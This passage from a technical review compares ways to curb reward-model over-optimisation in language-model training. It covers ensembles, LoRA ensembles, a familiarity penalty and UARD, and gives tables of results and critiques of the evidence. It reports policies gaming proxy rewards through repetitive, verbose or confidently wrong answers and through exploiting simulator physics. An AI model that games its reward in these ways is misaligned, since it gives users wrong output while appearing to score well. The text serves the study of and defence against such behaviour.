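| Single reward model | 0.2 | No over-optimisation, but a clear loss of gold reward |
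| Worst-case or variance rule | 0 | Less over-optimisation |
| Worst-case or variance rule | 0.01 | No over-optimisation and no notable loss of gold reward |

The result in the last row held across three seeds, and gold reward stayed stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. The result for the ensemble rules without a KL penalty comes from one seed, so it is less certain how much over-optimisation remains.

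Even with a coefficient of 0.01, the KL penalty adds up over a long answer. Answers in these runs could be 256 tokens long. If training makes every token in such an answer 1.5 times as likely, the log-ratio is about 104 and the penalty is about 1 point. With a coefficient of 0.2, the penalty would be about 21 points, regardless of the answer's quality. The KL and uncertainty penalties probably address different errors, since even a weak KL penalty eventually limits drift towards answers that all five reward models overrate.

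Performance on held-out comparisons did not show which reward models were safe to use alone. Best-of-N did not over-optimise against the reward model with the highest validation loss, but it did against others with lower losses. A developer therefore can't safely replace an ensemble with the member that predicts preferences best.

Training against a single reward model also produced long, repetitive answers. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, one policy said several times that Seattle–Tacoma is a major hub. The policies trained with the worst-case and variance rules repeated themselves less, but they put the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre. Reward models this small probably can't detect such errors, so they may all give a false answer a high score.

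### Pessimism or better averages

Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggested that ensembles help mainly through better average scores, not through penalising disagreement. Coste and colleagues report win rates that help separate the two effects. The table shows how often the gold model scored answers obtained with each rule higher than those obtained with a single reward model, when the reward models were trained on noisy labels.

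| Method | Reward model size | Mean rule | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-N | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-N | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-N, averaging the reward models accounts for most of the gain, and the variance penalty adds 0.4 to 3.6 points. In PPO, the penalty adds 7 to 8 points, and with the smallest reward models, averaging is barely better than using a single model. Each row uses only one ensemble, so another set of five models might give a different gap.

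The ensemble's variance during PPO also suggests that pessimism had its own effect. With noisy labels, variance rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximised the mean score, but by only 20% under the variance rule with a weight of 0.1. Maximising the mean also needed a KL coefficient of 0.1 for its best final result, ten times what the other rules needed.

This benefit shrinks when the members share an error, as they probably did with long responses in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

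### Making ensemble members differ

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to make ensembles both cheaper and more varied. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

The matrix $A$ has only a few rows and $B$ only a few columns, so the correction has far fewer parameters than $W_0$. Five reward models can share one pretrained model and differ only in their corrections. However, these reward models tend to be too similar for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty.

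To counter this, Zhai and colleagues stack the members' $A$ matrices into one tall matrix. During training they encourage a high value of

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}},$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of the stacked matrix. Suppose each of five members has an $A$ with a single row. If the rows are identical, the ratio is 1. If they are perpendicular and equally long, it is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24.

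Ensemble members with different parameters do not necessarily disagree where the reward is wrong. The part of the loss that fits the labellers' choices uses only the ensemble's average score. If one member's scores rise and another's fall by the same amount, the fit is unchanged, so this term does not push the members to agree, even on responses like those in the training data. Still, the diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually as the policy moved away from the reference. An ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly at first, then barely differed between good responses and over-optimised ones.

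Zhai and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is weakest when a bad response first appears. At the start of training, the log-ratio is zero for every response, so an overrated response keeps its full score until training has made it more likely. An uncertainty penalty can lower its score the first time the policy produces it.

They keep both penalties but apply them separately. The reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the average of

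$$r-\beta_2(u-\bar u),$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores and $\bar u$ is its average over earlier samples. The KL penalty is a separate loss, $\beta_1(\log[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}])^2$. For responses sampled from the current policy, its average gradient is exactly twice the gradient of the KL divergence, so it avoids the bias that K3 has in the loss.

To isolate the effect of the uncertainty penalty, Zhai and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts with and without it, using four seeds. The policy over-optimised the mean score of the diverse ensemble without the penalty but not with it, which is further evidence that averaging alone is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. However, they report no run with the uncertainty penalty and no KL term, so the experiment doesn't show that the uncertainty penalty can replace the KL penalty.

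The method also achieved a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF on both the summarisation and assistant tasks. The comparison tests several changes at once, because the baseline used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model. On the assistant task, that model predicted 68.5% of preferences correctly, against 72.0% for the diverse ensemble, so the ensemble's more accurate average score may explain part of the gain.

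### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid ensembles altogether. Their method reverses a technique for exploration, in which an agent earns a bonus in situations where a trained network makes poor predictions, because poor predictions suggest that the situation is new. They subtract the prediction error from the reward instead:

1. Sample answers from a language model to the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The answers need no labels.
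2. Run each answer through the reward model and record its internal representation after the tenth layer.
3. Train a second network to reproduce that representation.
4. In best-of-N, lower each candidate's score in proportion to the second network's squared error on it.

They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and checked its final answers automatically. They used GSM8K as the familiar test, and MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) to test whether the penalty also worked on other questions. The table gives the accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

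| Test set | Reward score only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty clearly reduced the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% relative gain over the reward model's final accuracy, which matches a comparison of the combined method's best result with the reward model's result at 512 samples. When both use 512 samples, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13% in relative terms.

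On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward score. Pessimism is supposed to correct a useful reward, so this result suggests that the reward model did more harm than good. Familiarity may also partly measure formatting. GSM8K prompts ask for the final answer in a particular format, and Yu and colleagues give examples in which the reward model favours wrong, wordy answers that omit this format, while the penalty favours answers that follow it. They acknowledge that familiarity alone filters out badly formatted answers.

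Formatting could therefore explain much of the improvement. BIG-Bench Hard includes many multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score far above 1.7%. Many of the answers chosen by reward may therefore have failed because the checker couldn't parse them. A useful control would discard badly formatted answers before applying the reward model. If the gain then disappeared, a simple format check would work just as well.

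The penalty depends on the reward model's representations. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best version of the method. A full-sized predictor had about half the error of smaller ones in predicting the representations but gave lower final accuracy, probably because it also learned to reproduce those of unfamiliar answers. Developers therefore can't use the predictor's training error to judge whether the penalty will work.

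Yu and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified model. Suppose the true reward and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_e$. Choosing the highest score among $N$ samples then gives an average true reward of

$$\frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_e^2/\sigma_R^2}}\;M_N,$$

where $M_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal variables and grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. If the error varies as much as the true reward, ordinary best-of-N gets 71% of the best possible result at every $N$. The pessimistic rule falls short by at most a fixed amount, so its share approaches 100%.

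This requires the uncertainty estimate to pick out exactly the features that cause errors. Ordinary best-of-N misses some of the possible gain in this model, but it never over-optimises, since its true reward keeps rising with $N$. The theorem therefore shows that pessimism can recover a missed gain, but it doesn't explain the decline on GSM8K.

None of these experiments trained a policy against the penalty. Reinforcement learning might find answers that are easy to predict and score highly but are wrong. Best-of-N with 512 samples is a weak test of that risk because it moves only 5.2 nats from the reference.

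### Gridworlds and simulated robots

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* does train agents without a KL penalty towards a reference policy, but the tasks are much simpler than writing text. The method, UARD, learns five estimates of each action's long-term value and also measures disagreement among three simulated annotators. In the gridworlds, the agent usually chooses the action with the highest value of

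$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. With the paper's settings of $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, standard deviations of 1 from both sources divide the value by 3.

Dividing a negative value by uncertainty makes a bad action look better. For example, an action worth −6 would count as −2 after division by 3. The ranking of actions also depends on where zero is. Suppose one action is worth 2 with no uncertainty and another is worth 5 with a divisor of 2. The second scores higher, by 2.5 to 2. If we add 10 to both values, the first scores higher, by 12 to 7.5. RLHF reward models have no natural zero, so a developer would have to choose one before using this formula.

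In the gridworlds, the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 for each step. Trap squares pay 4 but are bad under the true reward. The next table shows how often agents entered the trap on the smallest grid:

| Agent | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties measured but not used to discount values | 13.5 |
| Discounting for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
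| Discounting for disagreement among value estimates only | 4 |
| Full UARD | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty made little difference unless the agent also used it to discount values. On a larger grid with three traps, UARD reduced trap visits by 93.6% relative to a standard deep Q-network. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper gives two counts of UARD's trap visits over the last 100 episodes on that grid, 10 and 274.

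It is also unclear how often the agent reached the goal. On the larger grid, going straight there would earn about 8.2 per episode (10 minus the penalty for 18 steps), but UARD averaged 1.23. On the smallest grid, its true return of −4.0 is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap, yet its observed return of 9.1 is about what an agent would get by going straight to the goal. These two returns are inconsistent, and avoiding traps is less impressive if the agent rarely completes the task.

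The simulated annotators also make the traps easier to detect. One annotator's ratings are five times as noisy on traps as elsewhere, so the annotators disagree more on the squares the agent should avoid. Human labellers may instead agree that a deceptive response, such as a confident but wrong answer, looks good. The result that uses only disagreement among value estimates avoids this problem and still shows a reduction of about 75%.

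The paper then applies UARD to Hopper and Walker2d, standard simulations in which a one-legged and a two-legged body learn to move forward. On Walker2d, standard algorithms reached returns of about 350, while UARD stayed near 110, the level of a reference policy trained to avoid jerky movements. The paper interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator's physics. But a policy can also earn a higher return by walking faster, and well-trained agents commonly score in the thousands on Walker2d, so UARD may just have learned more slowly.

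These results are only weak evidence about language models. An agent in a small grid visits the same squares thousands of times, so its value estimates for the good ones can come to agree. A language model rarely writes the same response twice, so its reward model must score new text by its resemblance to old text. The comparisons also leave out the KL penalty used in RLHF. One baseline limits the KL divergence from the previous policy at each update, but over many updates the agent can still move any distance from its starting policy.

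### What the penalties cost

A KL penalty needs one coefficient and one pass through the reference model for each response. The uncertainty penalties need more coefficients and more passes, and they can discourage good behaviour in different ways.

| Method | Extra computation | Further choices | Good behaviour at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models (Coste and colleagues) | Training, storing and running five models | Ensemble size and variance weight | Answers that one model underrates |
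| LoRA ensemble (Zhai and colleagues) | Five sets of scores, plus singular values during training | Diversity weight and uncertainty coefficient | Good responses close to the training data |
| Prediction error (Yu and colleagues) | One small network and about one more reward-model pass | Penalty weight, layer and predictor design | Correct answers in an unfamiliar form |
| UARD | Two to three times the training cost | Three coefficients | Reaching the goal |

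The memory and computation that separate reward models need depend on their size. Five 44-million-parameter models are small beside a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, but five 1.3-billion-parameter models total more than four times its size. LoRA saves most of the memory. Zhai and colleagues trained only 1.25% as many parameters as their 7-billion-parameter reward model contains. LoRA saves less computation during scoring, because each ensemble member still has to process the response with its own corrections. Both ensemble methods also keep the KL term, so a developer has to compute both penalties.

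An ensemble can still be worth the extra computation. Adding an ensemble penalty let Coste and colleagues reduce the KL coefficient in their PPO runs from 0.2 to 0.01 and keep gold reward that was lost under the stronger KL penalty. They found that ensembles of four and five models usually did about equally well, that ensembles of three did noticeably worse, and that most reasonable variance weights worked.

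Yu and colleagues' weight had to be chosen more carefully. On a scale from 0 (reward score only) to 1 (familiarity only), a weight of 0.2 raised accuracy at 512 samples from 71.2% to only 72.5%, while 0.8 raised it to 81.0%. They could compare weights this way because they had the correct answers. The proxy reward can't replace correct answers when choosing a coefficient, because an uncertainty penalty can lower the proxy score while raising the gold reward, as it did in Zhai and colleagues' summarisation runs.
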